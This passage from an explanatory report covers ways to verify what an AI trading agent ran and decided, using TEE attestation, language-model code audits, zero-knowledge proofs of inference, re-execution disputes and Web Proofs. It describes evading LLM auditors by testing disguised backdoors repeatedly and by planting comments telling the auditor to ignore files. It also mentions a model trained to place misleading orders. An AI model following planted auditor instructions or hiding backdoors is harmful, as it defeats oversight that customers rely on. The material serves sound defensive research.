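Now suppose the cooperative can't read the source code because the company selling the trading agent keeps it secret to protect its strategy. The company can publish the correct measurement, and the cooperative can confirm that the TEE is running a program with that measurement, but it still doesn't know what the program does. Allen and colleagues point out that attestation alone cannot convince a verifier that hidden code has any particular property, such as having no backdoor.

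A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so the company could use one to prove that its code has some property while keeping the code private. Allen and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. The proof covers a fixed piece of code and doesn't show that the agent now trading is running that code. Also, many of the properties that matter, such as having no unsafe dependencies or complying with a data policy, are too open-ended to express easily in the mathematical form such proofs need.

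Showing that a proof about code applies to the live agent is fairly simple. The proof applies if it concerns code with a certain hash and a TEE reports that it is running code with the same hash. Expressing the property to be proved is still difficult, and proving it still takes substantial resources. Imamura considers zero-knowledge proofs possible in principle here but impractical for heavy work such as compiling large programs or auditing code with an AI model, because proving takes more resources as the computation gets more complex.

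Allen and colleagues propose having a language model audit the code inside a TEE, and Breckenridge and colleagues describe the procedure. The company sends its secret code to an auditing program in a TEE, where a language model reads it and writes a verdict. The TEE then issues a certificate containing the verdict, the hash of the code and an attestation of the auditing program. When the cooperative later connects to the trading agent, the agent's own TEE reports the hash of the code it is running. If the two hashes match, the verdict applies to that agent. The company can give the same certificate to all its customers without showing them the code.

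With a compiled program, the auditor reads the source but the agent's TEE measures the binary, so the cooperative must also check that the binary was built from that source. Imamura uses an attested build for this. The build certificate links the source to the binary, and the audit certificate links the same source to the verdict. The cooperative checks that both certificates contain the same source hash and build settings, and that the binary in the build certificate matches the one now running.

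There is still little evidence that this works. Breckenridge and colleagues tried their auditor on a toy web server, where it found a password-like access key written into the code and a flaw that would let attackers tamper with database queries. Imamura's prototype checked a Python script inside a TEE, using a conventional security scanner rather than a language model, and produced a valid certificate. These tests show that a TEE can issue such certificates, but not how often an auditor would miss a carefully hidden backdoor.

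Allen and colleagues list as an open research question how reliable these audits are and whether they can withstand code written to pass them while concealing a backdoor. Customers can trust the auditor only if its program and instructions are public, but this also lets the company test its code on its own computers until the code passes. Suppose the auditor misses a certain backdoor 5% of the time, and the company disguises it in 20 different ways. If the chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will pass. The company then shows its customers only the certificate for that version. An honest company can also withhold verdicts that are unflattering but harmless, so a missing report isn't proof of fraud.

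Imamura recommends that customers specify which audits they require. This prevents a developer from choosing an easy test, but the developer can still revise the code until it passes the required one. The code can also contain text addressed to the auditor, such as a comment telling it to ignore a certain file. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), a similar design, starts the record of the audit from a hash of the audited files, so a developer can still plant such instructions before the audit begins but can't adapt them to the auditor's questions.

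Breckenridge and colleagues leave attacks on code audits to future work. They did attack a different certificate from the same system, in which a model rates someone's expertise in a type of product from their purchase history. Spending a modest amount on misleading purchases shifted the rating noticeably. Hiding a backdoor is a different task, but a developer who controls all the code has more freedom than a shopper who can only add purchases. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) earlier proposed a similar audit and described the result as a "soft guarantee".

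The audit would help the cooperative most with specific questions about the code, such as whether it can export the wallet key or accept orders from the operator. It would help less in judging whether the agent is inclined to place misleading orders, which depends mainly on the model and the prompt. An auditor in a TEE can test a model and certify the scores, but a test score is weaker evidence than a line of code that forbids an action.

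### Trust in the chip maker and the host

Every attestation depends on the chip's manufacturer. Allen and colleagues observe that outsiders can't rule out a backdoor in the processor or in the attestation system. A manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and verifiers might never notice. This wouldn't necessarily let the manufacturer read the memory of a TEE already running elsewhere. The cooperative can probably accept this risk for a $4,040 sale, but a central bank might not.

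Honest manufacturers also make mistakes, and flaws in TEEs have sometimes let attackers steal secrets or forge attestations using software alone. The manufacturer can usually issue a repair and revoke certificates for the older version. Anyone holding an audit certificate from that version can then rerun the audit on a repaired machine. But the cooperative can't rerun a trade from six months ago, so if the flaw existed at the time, the attestation for that trade becomes weaker evidence.

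Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation on current chips. Breckenridge and colleagues note that the vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models. The vendors designed these TEEs to resist hostile software, including a hostile operating system. Allen and colleagues add that chipmakers gave up some physical protection in newer server chips to cover much more memory, a trade-off that Intel's documentation describes.

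The machine's location therefore matters a great deal. If the cooperative's operator keeps it in its own office, the attestation comes from hardware that one of the suspects could have tampered with. The attestation is stronger evidence if the operator rents the TEE from a large cloud company and never has access to the building. The cloud company could still cheat, but it has little reason to care about the price of the cooperative's token. Imamura recommends such neutral hosts for the build and audit services too. Allen and colleagues mention recent designs that add evidence that the machine is a particular registered one in a secured data centre.

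### Confidential computing on GPUs

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which an ordinary processor's TEE doesn't protect. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. It became generally available for the H100 chip in June 2024 and also covers the newer Blackwell chips. The system encrypts data that passes between the processor and the GPU, and the verifier checks an attestation from each.

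The cost used to be a common objection, but it is now small for most uses. On the H100, the figures that Allen and colleagues cite are under 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads on the same machine with the protection on and off. They measured these losses in speed on B200 chips:

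| Workload | Loss |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with adapted software | under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | about 1.5% |
| Running a large model on eight GPUs | about 3% |
| Running models with unadapted software or unsuitable settings | 30–40% |
| Training a model on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

With a 3% loss, an operator needs about 103 GPUs to do the work of 100. With a 35% loss, it needs about 154, so the software setup greatly affects the price. Most of the avoidable loss comes from sending instructions to the GPU, since each submission takes at least 12 microseconds longer over the encrypted connection. In a synthetic test, protection made one step of a model's output take 2.41 times as long when the program sent 181 separate instructions, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them into one submission.

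*The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the losses to the connection between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. On the newer B300 chip, the GPU's own calculations ran at almost exactly their normal speed. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting small losses, but they report that NVIDIA reached a similar result. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes. That time matters little for an agent that runs for weeks and trades a few times a day, but it could matter for a service that starts a new agent for every purchase.

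GPU attestation helps only if the model runs on hardware the verifier can check. If the cooperative's agent sends its inputs to another company's model, the agent's TEE can attest to the program that sent the request and recorded the reply, but not to the model that produced the reply.

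## Can it be proved that a given model produced the decision?

An attestation can tie the cooperative's orders to an approved program if the verifier trusts the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. Researchers have developed other ways to check that a particular model produced an answer, and most of them work on ordinary hardware. They would help the cooperative find out whether the model it approved decided to buy 400 units, or whether the operator swapped in a cheaper model or made up the reply.

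### Stating the claim

If θ stands for the model's weights, f_θ for the calculation it carries out with them, x for its input and y for its output, the claim is:

y = f_θ(x)

For the buy order, θ is the weights of the approved model, x is everything the agent's program sent to the model just before the order, and y is the reply that contains the order. The operator has to publish a commitment to θ beforehand. Otherwise it could search for a model that gives the answer it wants and claim afterwards that it had used that one.

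A model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each token at random from the likely ones. The draws depend on a starting number, the seed r, so the full claim is y = f_θ(x, r). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving such claims, adds the condition that the operator must not choose r. If the model had a 1% chance of placing the order, an operator who could try 300 seeds would have a 95% chance of finding one that produced it.

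### Rounding and the order of addition

Even with the same seed, two honest runs can give different replies. Computers usually run models with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In the common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10^16 are 2 apart, so the computer cannot store 10^16 + 1. The order of additions then affects the result:

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

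10^16 + (−10^16 + 1) = 10^16 − 10^16 = 0

In the second line, the computer rounds −10^16 + 1 to −10^16, and the 1 disappears.

A GPU adds long lists of numbers by splitting them among thousands of small processes. How it splits them can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of other requests it is handling at the time. Because of rounding, a different split can slightly change the total. The difference is usually too small to change the reply. But if "buy" and "hold" are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. A verifier who reruns the model and gets "hold" when the operator reported "buy" cannot tell from this alone whether the operator cheated.

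### How a proof system checks a model

A proof system avoids floating-point numbers by rewriting the model as a long list of equations in whole numbers. Suppose a toy model multiplies the inputs 4 and 5 by the weights 3 and 2 and adds the results, which gives 22. It then divides by 8 and rounds to the nearest whole number, which gives 3. To express the rounding as an equation, the prover (whoever makes the proof) supplies an answer c and a remainder u such that:

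22 + 4 = 8c + u, with u between 0 and 7

The only solution is c = 3 and u = 2. A prover who claimed c = 4 would need a remainder of −6, which is out of range.

A real model needs billions of equations, and checking them one by one would take longer than running the model. Instead, the prover commits to all the numbers, and only then does the verifier pick a random number z. If e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on are the amounts by which the equations fail, the verifier asks for the value of:

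e₁ + e₂z + e₃z² + …

If every equation holds, the sum is 0 for every z. If even one equation fails, a sum with a billion terms is 0 for fewer than a billion values of z. The verifier picks z from a much larger range, so a cheat will almost certainly fail. Solberg uses a more refined version of this check and puts the probability of error in each round at about 1 in 10^31.

The verifier doesn't have to add up the billion terms either. In the sumcheck protocol, the prover sends about 30 short messages, one each time the remaining sum halves, and the verifier then checks a few committed values at a random point. In practice, a hash of the earlier messages supplies the random numbers, so anyone can check the finished proof later without contacting the prover.

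These systems calculate with remainders, as the toy signature in the first section did, which can create loopholes. If the system divides everything by 97 and keeps the remainder, 22 and 119 count as the same number. A prover could then pass off 119 as the answer when the correct answer is 22, unless another rule limits how large the answer can be. When Solberg removed one such limit from a step in Sable, the verifier accepted a forgery it had previously rejected.

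### The expensive steps

Multiplication and addition fit easily into equations, but softmax and normalisation, two common steps, do not. Softmax turns scores into probabilities using exponentials and division. Normalisation keeps the model's internal values in a steady range using square roots. Proof systems usually replace these functions with tables, and the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in the table.

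Softmax takes the longest to prove because of attention, the part of the model that compares each token with itself and every earlier one. For a text of 4,096 tokens, one such comparison produces about 8.4 million scores. The open model Qwen2.5-32B makes 40 of these comparisons in each of its 64 layers, so the prover has to look up about 21 billion scores. A text four times as long produces sixteen times as many scores. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how developers trained a model, includes similar proofs. In that system, softmax took 56–64% of the proving time for texts of 512 tokens, while normalisation took about 3 of the 41–59 seconds.

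Quantisation makes these proofs practical by storing the model's values as small whole numbers. Sable uses 8-bit numbers for most multiplications, which makes the model slightly less accurate. Its version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most likely next token as the ordinary version at 86.3% of positions in a test text. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the ordinary version, and 88.0% on school maths problems, compared with 88.6%. Using 12-bit numbers in part of the attention step would recover about a third of the loss in predicting text, but Solberg estimates that proofs would take 30–68% longer.

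*Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving time depends more on the length of the text than on the precision of the model's weights. In its tests, increasing the text from 4 to 32 tokens made proofs of two small GPT-2 models take about 1.8 times as long.

A proof about the whole-number model can show where the order came from only if the cooperative's agent ran that model, not an ordinary floating-point one, when it traded. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, describes a test in which none of 192 replies generated with ordinary floating-point numbers matched the whole-number model's top choice at every token. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, is trying to prove replies from ordinary models, including their random draws, but reports a time of 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

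### Proving times and costs

Proofs for large models became much faster in 2026. Solberg compares Sable with zkLLM, a system from 2024, and with FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An earlier system for small models is that of Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT* (2025). The table gives Solberg's figures for all four:

| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
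| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million weights | not stated | 16-core processor | 21.8 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 GPU | 223 s |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 30.5 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 84.7 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |
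| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion weights | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 398 s |

FlashProve and zkLLM hide the model's weights but Sable does not, so the systems don't all prove the same thing. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Even so, the improvement is large. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that VerInf, an earlier system, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model. At its rate of about 110 tokens a second, FlashProve would take about nine seconds.

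Older estimates can overstate how impractical proofs were. *DiFR* (2025) cited a calculation that zkLLM would need 23 days to commit to the model and 18 days to prove a reply of 2,000 tokens. The calculation unnecessarily repeats both steps for every token. The prover has to commit to the model only once, which took 986 seconds, and a single pass over the finished text gives the model's predictions at every position.

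FlashProve uses 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each proof is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. The prover first takes 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers about 16 million requests. The main limitation for an agent is that FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, which a mandate, recent prices and stored notes could easily exceed.

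FlashProve also leaves some details of the reply unchecked. It assumes that the model always picks the most likely token, so it doesn't cover tokens chosen at random. By default it checks one token per request, though Ticong reports that checking every token was no slower. Solberg notes that it also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. If the model wrote "buy 400 units at $100 only if the price falls below $98", an operator could remove everything after "$100" and still have a valid proof.

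Sable does check the random draws and the point where the reply ends, and it handles up to 16,384 tokens. A proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its whole-number model, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Proving the cooperative's three decisions (to buy, cancel and sell) would therefore cost about 19 cents and take less than five minutes. If the agent made a decision every five minutes around the clock, proving them all would cost about $18 a day.

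The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 MiB, too large to send with every reply, and takes 19 seconds to check. Each proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Solberg therefore recommends the current version for auditors of models whose weights are already public.

A verifier of either system has to trust the cryptography and the checking software, but not the operator or any particular chip. The result is final as soon as the proof passes. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol and a slow version of the checker. The fast version hasn't been verified this way, although it agreed with the slow one in every test.

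The verifier also has to know which model the commitment represents. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from published weights. If the weights are secret, the commitment shows only that the same model answered each time. The next section discusses this problem.

Proving only part of the model's computation takes less computing power. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) adapts an open-source system called DeepProve to prove a random sample of the model's layers, which made it possible to test a model with 70 billion weights. A sample is likely to reveal that a completely different model was used but, like the spot check of the audit trail in the first section, would usually miss a single alteration.

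### Rerunning the model after a complaint

Accepting a reply provisionally and rerunning the model only if someone objects usually takes less computation. The operator puts down collateral, publishes a commitment to the input and output, and waits for a fixed challenge window. During that time, anyone with the model and the input can repeat the computation and challenge the operator if the result is different. A referee, often a program on a blockchain, decides who is right. If the operator is wrong, it loses its collateral, and the challenger gets part of it.

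The referee may be far too slow to run a language model, but bisection lets it settle the dispute by checking a single step. Suppose the computation has 2^30 steps, or about a billion, and each side has committed to the state after every step. The two sides agree on the starting state but not on the final one.

The referee asks both sides for their hash of the state at the halfway point. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half. If they differ, it began in the first half. In both cases, half the steps remain, and the two sides still agree on the state at the start of that half and disagree at its end. The referee then repeats the procedure:

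| Rounds completed | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,073,741,824 |
| 1 | 536,870,912 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 |
| 20 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1 |

The referee carries out the last step itself, perhaps a single multiplication, and sees which side got it wrong. Splitting the disputed part into more pieces each round reduces the number of rounds, but the two sides compare more hashes in each one. With 32 pieces, six rounds are enough to narrow 2^30 steps to one, because 32^6 equals 2^30.

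This method needs at least one honest challenger who has the model, the input and suitable hardware, and who acts before the challenge window closes. If nobody checks, a false result becomes final. Checking costs money, and a challenger who rarely finds cheating rarely earns a reward, so people may stop checking because operators have been honest.

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, calculate when cheating stops paying. If π is the chance of a successful challenge, G the operator's gain and S the collateral it would lose, cheating loses money on average when:

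(1 − π)G − πS < 0

With the first section's $5,000 deposit and $2,000 gain, π has to be above 2/7, or about 29%. But the formula assumes that an operator who is caught also loses the gain. If the operator made its $2,000 by selling its own tokens on the exchange, those sales would normally not be reversed, so it would keep the gain and π would have to be above 40%.

The challenge window does not delay the trade, so the exchange could fill the 400-unit order long before the window closed. A successful challenge would punish the operator but not undo the purchase. The cooperative's wallet could hold each order until the window had passed, but the price might have moved by then. Waiting about two minutes for a proof from Sable would be more practical for a treasury, though still far too slow for a dealer who changes prices every second.

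### Making reruns match exactly

Rerunning the model can settle a dispute only if the referee can tell rounding differences from cheating. EigenAI, a service from Eigen Labs, avoids this problem by making honest runs produce identical results. The operator and the verifiers use the same GPU type, driver and software versions. The program always adds partial sums in pairs, in the same order, and chooses tokens with a recorded seed. The developers also had to switch on error correction in the memory, because a faulty memory chip could otherwise change the result.

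Alves and colleagues tested the system with 1,000 prompts on two machines with H100 GPUs. They hashed the prompt, the model's scores and the reply together, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. The hashes still matched when they changed the number of requests the GPU handled together by up to 20%. The fixed order made replies about 1.8% slower.

When Alves and colleagues compared an H100 with an older A100, none of the hashes matched. The scores differed by only about 10^-7, so the replies may often have been the same, but even a difference that small changes the hash. A verifier therefore needs the same type of GPU as the operator to use this check. To rerun a whole day's trading, rather than a single decision, the verifier would also need a record of everything the exchange returned. The researchers plan to add signed logs of such outside calls.

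EigenAI keeps requests encrypted, so in a dispute a committee of verifiers decrypts and reruns them inside TEEs. Alves and colleagues write that one honest rerun is enough to detect fraud, but punishment depends on a committee vote. The operator loses its collateral unless two thirds of the committee confirm its output, so a dishonest group with just over a third of the votes could punish an honest operator. People who rely on the result therefore have to trust the TEEs and assume that verifiers holding at least two thirds of the collateral are honest.

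### Allowing small differences

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets operators use different GPUs and allows small differences between runs. The researchers first ran each model on several types of GPU and measured how much the results of every operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, varied. They set the limits on acceptable differences at three times the largest variation they measured. The model's owner publishes these limits along with commitments to the model's weights and structure.

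A challenger who reruns the model and finds a difference beyond the limits can open a dispute. The two sides narrow the dispute to one operation by repeatedly splitting the model into parts. The referee then calculates the largest error that rounding could have caused in that operation. If the operator's result is off by more than this, the operator loses. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operation and votes using the tighter, measured limits. The vote is reliable only if most members are honest.

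TAO slowed replies by only 0.3% on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. It raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs. Like EigenAI, it leaves the result provisional until the challenge window closes.

A dishonest operator could use the permitted differences to change the decision. Yao and colleagues tested this by very slightly altering the values inside the model to try to make it choose a different next token while keeping every operation within its limit. Up to 2.4% of attempts on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the calculated rounding limits alone, but none succeeded against the tighter, measured limits.

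However, the tests of TAO used target tokens chosen at random from the whole vocabulary, and most of those were already very unlikely. Even the easiest group of targets on Qwen3-8B scored about 18 points below the leading token on the model's internal scale, and the average attack closed less than one point of that gap. If the model gives "buy" a 60% chance and "hold" a 40% chance, the gap is only 0.4 points. A similar attack could probably reverse that decision, so TAO offers much weaker protection when the model is nearly undecided.

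### Checking the model's internal values

Statistical checks need even less computation, but they give weaker evidence. While the model generates a reply, the operator saves a short fingerprint of its activations, the intermediate values the model calculates for each token. A verifier with the same model later runs it on the finished text and compares the fingerprints, allowing for small rounding differences. This is faster than generating the reply again because the model can process all the finished tokens at once.

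The fingerprints in *TOPLOC* (2025) take up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 KB for a reply of 1,000 tokens. In tests on different types of GPU, the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. *DiFR* describes a similar method. According to a summary by MATS, an AI safety research programme, it could almost perfectly detect that a model had been compressed to 4-bit numbers from two tokens of output.

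The operator can also commit to all the activations and then reveal a random sample for the verifier to recompute. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) does this by following a path through the network. Committing to a run of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with zkLLM. The verifier could check the sample in 12 milliseconds. But if an operator changed only a few values, the path would probably miss them.

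These methods work well against an operator who secretly uses a cheaper model to save money, but less well against one who wants to place a particular order. That operator could write "buy 400 at $100" by hand, run the genuine model once over the prompt and this text, and save the fingerprint. The activations would be genuine because the model processed the text, even though it didn't generate it.

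A verifier can make this harder by also checking how likely the model was to choose each token. That would expose an order the model would almost never have placed, but not a plausible one. If the verifier knows the seed, it can also check whether the random draws lead to the same tokens, except where the choice was close enough for rounding to change it.

Some statistical methods also depend on secrets that an operator could learn. SVIP, an earlier system, trains a second model to recognise genuine activations and relies on a secret that only customers should know. According to *TOPLOC*, an operator might get the secret by becoming a customer. SVIP also needs a trusted outsider to retrain the second model.

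A statistical check can give an answer within seconds and adds little overhead for the operator. But the verifier needs a copy of the model's weights, and anyone else has to trust the verifier's report or repeat the check. The limits for acceptable differences come from tests, so an attack that nobody tested might still get through.

### A valid proof of a bad decision

Suppose the cooperative gets a valid proof that the approved model, given the recorded input, replied with an order for 400 units. This shows that the operator didn't substitute a cheaper model or make up the reply. But the proof would still be valid if the input contained a false market price of $140, which would make $100 look like a bargain.

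The proof would also pass if someone had trained the model to place large orders and cancel them. The commitment fixes the model's weights, but it doesn't show how the model came to have them or how it behaves in other situations.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Web 4.0* that people can verify a simple rule-based trading bot against its specification, but cannot do the same for a language model of 13 billion weights with current proof systems. Sable and FlashProve can now prove what much larger models computed, but proving that a model meets a specification is a different task. The cooperative's mandate sets limits on price and quantity, which a program can check. To prove that buying 400 more units was sensible, someone would first have to define "sensible" just as precisely.

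## What can be proved when the model and the data belong to outside companies?

Most agents use a model run by an outside company. The cooperative's agent probably sends its inputs to a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and gets its prices from another company's server. The operator has neither the model's weights nor the price service's records, so it can't produce the proofs of inference described in the previous section. It can still prove that a particular server received a particular request and sent back a particular reply.

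### Why a saved web session proves nothing

Agents connect to these servers over TLS, the encryption protocol behind "https" addresses. In an opening handshake, the server proves its identity and the two sides agree on a secret key. They use the key to encrypt each message and to calculate a tag that lets the recipient check whether anyone altered the message on the way.

Both sides hold the same key, so either can make a valid tag. Suppose the key is 31, and the tag is the encrypted message times the key, divided by 97, keeping the remainder. If the server sends the encrypted price 52, its tag is 60. The operator can replace 52 with 75 in its saved copy and calculate the matching tag, 94, exactly as the server would have done. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares such a recording to a screenshot of a bank balance, which its owner could have edited. (TLSNotary is open-source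 software from the Ethereum Foundation for certifying web sessions.)

In *Binding Agent ID* (2025), the agent's machine records its own TLS session and then makes a zero-knowledge proof about the recording. Unless somebody else witnessed the session, an operator could forge the recording and then make a correct proof about it. No later calculation could expose the forgery, because it would look the same as an honest recording.

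### Web Proofs

A Web Proof adds a witness, called the notary, during the session. In the method introduced by a system called DECO, the operator's machine and the notary jointly carry out the client's side of the handshake, and each gets only part of the key. The connection looks ordinary to the server.

In the toy example, the key is 31, and the operator could hold 12 of it and the notary 19. When the encrypted price 52 arrives, the operator computes 42 as its part of the tag and the notary computes 18, which add up to the server's tag of 60. To forge a tag for 75, the operator would have to add its own part, 27, to the notary's part, 67, which it doesn't have. The operator can obtain the whole key only after committing to the encrypted reply, when it can no longer change the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data, so it never learns the price.

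The notary then signs a statement that it took part in the session, including commitments to what each side sent. The operator can reveal some parts of the session and hide others, using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the revealed parts match the commitments. It would normally hide its API key, the password for its account with the model company. The cooperative should insist on seeing the rest of the request, because the operator could otherwise hide an instruction telling the agent to place a large buy order.

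The notary and the operator together hold the whole key, so they could invent a session. The cooperative can rule this out by running the notary itself. But the resulting proof wouldn't convince the regulator, who might suspect the cooperative and the operator of inventing a price that excuses the 400-unit order. To convince both the cooperative and the regulator, the operator needs a notary they both trust.

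TLSNotary suggests reducing this trust by requiring signed statements from several independent notaries. That works for a bank balance, which should be the same in every session, but less well for a language model, which may give a different answer each time the agent asks. Splitting the notary's role in a single session among several organisations would avoid the problem, but in June 2026 TLSNotary considered that not yet practical.

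Joint handshakes are also slow on ordinary connections. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), certifying a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply took 3.6 seconds on a simulated fibre connection and 14.5 seconds on cable. Most of the delay on slow lines comes from uploading about 30 MB of cryptographic material, which the operator has to do before the handshake begins. At 5 megabits a second, the upload alone takes about 52 seconds.

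TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the notary connects to the server and forwards the encrypted traffic. The operator holds the whole key but can't alter messages that the notary has already recorded. Afterwards the operator proves, without revealing the key, that it belongs to the handshake the notary saw and that the server's authentication tags match it. This took 1.0 to 1.6 seconds in the same tests. The method's weakness is that an attacker who can divert the notary's connection to the server could supply replies from a fake server.

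TLSNotary has released its first beta version. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops it, planned a production-grade release for the second half of 2026 but has paused work on TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol. TLSNotary therefore can't currently be used with servers that accept only TLS 1.3.

### TEE proxies

A TEE proxy is a program that relays requests and replies from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and signs a record of what passed through. An attestation shows which program did the relaying. The idea goes back to a system called Town Crier. Like a Web Proof, a TEE proxy works with existing servers, but it is usually much faster because it makes an ordinary TLS connection and needs no joint cryptography.

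But the proxy has to decrypt everything it relays, so anyone who extracts data from the TEE gets the API key and the prompt. With a Web Proof, the notary can't decrypt the key or the prompt.

According to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, used to verify payments with a forwarding notary and a signing key that only Peer held. For speed, it recently moved the verification into a TEE in Amazon's cloud, which cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one. The move also made it harder for Peer to certify a payment that never happened, because the key is now available only to code that Amazon's system attests. But each user's login token now enters the TEE, where the program can read it. TLSNotary, which openly prefers its own approach, regards this as a loss of privacy and suggests putting the notary inside a TEE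 instead, where it would still receive only encrypted traffic.

| Method | Who connects to the server | What the witness can read | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Proof with a joint handshake | The operator | Encrypted traffic | The notary |
| Web Proof with a forwarding notary | The notary | Encrypted traffic and the server's address | The notary and its network connection |
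| TEE proxy | The proxy | Everything, inside the TEE | The chip maker, the machine's host and the proxy's code |

### VET: one verifier for each component

A single certified exchange isn't enough to check a trade, because the agent reads from several services before it decides. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine the evidence. VET stands for "verifiable execution traces". The paper grew out of a workshop paper, *Proofs of Autonomy* (Grigor, Schroeder de Witt and Martinovic), which tested Web Proofs on a cryptocurrency-trading agent.

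VET starts from an agent identity document, which lists the agent's model and tools. Each component's entry gives its name, web address and verification method. For a model checked by Web Proofs, the entry includes the notary's public key, the protocol version and the hashes of two small programs. One program turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the reply. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so an operator who replaces the model or the notary creates a different agent.

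VET treats the model (the "core") and each tool as a function. If the price service is tool t, a proof about one of its replies is evidence for:

r = tool_t(x)

Here x is the request and r the reply. The core takes the conversation so far, h, and returns some text y and a set of tool calls T:

(y, T) = Core(h)

Suppose the price service reports a price of $100, the agent puts that price in its next request to the model, and the model replies with an order to buy 400 units. A TEE proxy certifies the first exchange and a notary certifies the second. The verifier checks each certificate, then checks that the price in the model's request is the one the price service sent and that the disputed order is the one in the model's reply. If the operator had written $140 into the request instead, both certificates would still be genuine, but the verifier would reject the trace because the prices wouldn't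 match.

The composition theorem states that if every component's proof system is complete and sound, so is the combined one. Grigor and colleagues write Adv for the attackers that a proof system can withstand. The combined system withstands:

Adv_agent = Adv_core ∩ Adv_tool 1 ∩ Adv_tool 2 ∩ …

The symbol ∩ means that the combination withstands only the attackers that every component withstands. For example, the Web Proof withstands an operator who hasn't corrupted the notary, and the TEE proxy withstands one who hasn't broken into the chip, so together they withstand only an operator who has done neither. Adding a component with new trust assumptions can therefore weaken the whole but never strengthen it.

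An honest trace passes because each of its proofs passes. If the verifier accepts an order that the agent never produced, at least one piece of the trace must be false, because the pieces fit together. Someone must then have forged that piece's proof, which contradicts the assumption that every component's proof system is sound. The chance of at least one forgery is at most the sum of the chances for each proof. If a day's trading needs 50 proofs and an attacker can forge each with a chance of one in a billion, the total is at most one in 20 million.

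VET's guarantees depend largely on its assumptions. The notary may be curious about the data but must follow the protocol, keep its signing key safe and not collude with the operator. Every outside service must behave as its documentation describes. VET also doesn't yet guarantee that a proof is fresh, so an operator could present Monday's decision to buy 400 units as Thursday's. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding timestamps or public random numbers to prevent this. The operator can also withhold results, which the next section covers.

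No outside service vouches for text that the operator supplies itself, such as the agent's stored notes, so a verifier has to check that text in some other way. Even after a decision is certified, the operator can sign a different order with the same wallet key. That order would have no matching trace, so the cooperative could treat any order without one as suspect, or have its wallet reject it.

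### VeriTrade, and why long conversations cost more

Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent called VeriTrade to try this out. It gets prices from CoinGecko and measures sentiment with data from Polymarket, a prediction market. Both sources are public, so a TEE proxy certifies their data. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 makes the decisions, and Web Proofs certify its replies because the requests contain an API key and may contain a private prompt. The agent trades on CoW Swap, a decentralised exchange. With each decision, it submits a trace that anyone can check.

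An authenticated decision averaged 5.80 seconds with Web Proofs for the model and 4.20 seconds with a TEE proxy, over 20 runs each. The extra 1.6 seconds would hardly matter to a treasury that trades a few times a day. The researchers did not test how well the agent or its proofs withstood attack.

The cost grows as a conversation gets longer. In separate tests, each message added a request of 500 bytes and a reply of 1 KB. These are the average times in seconds:

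| Model | No proof | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
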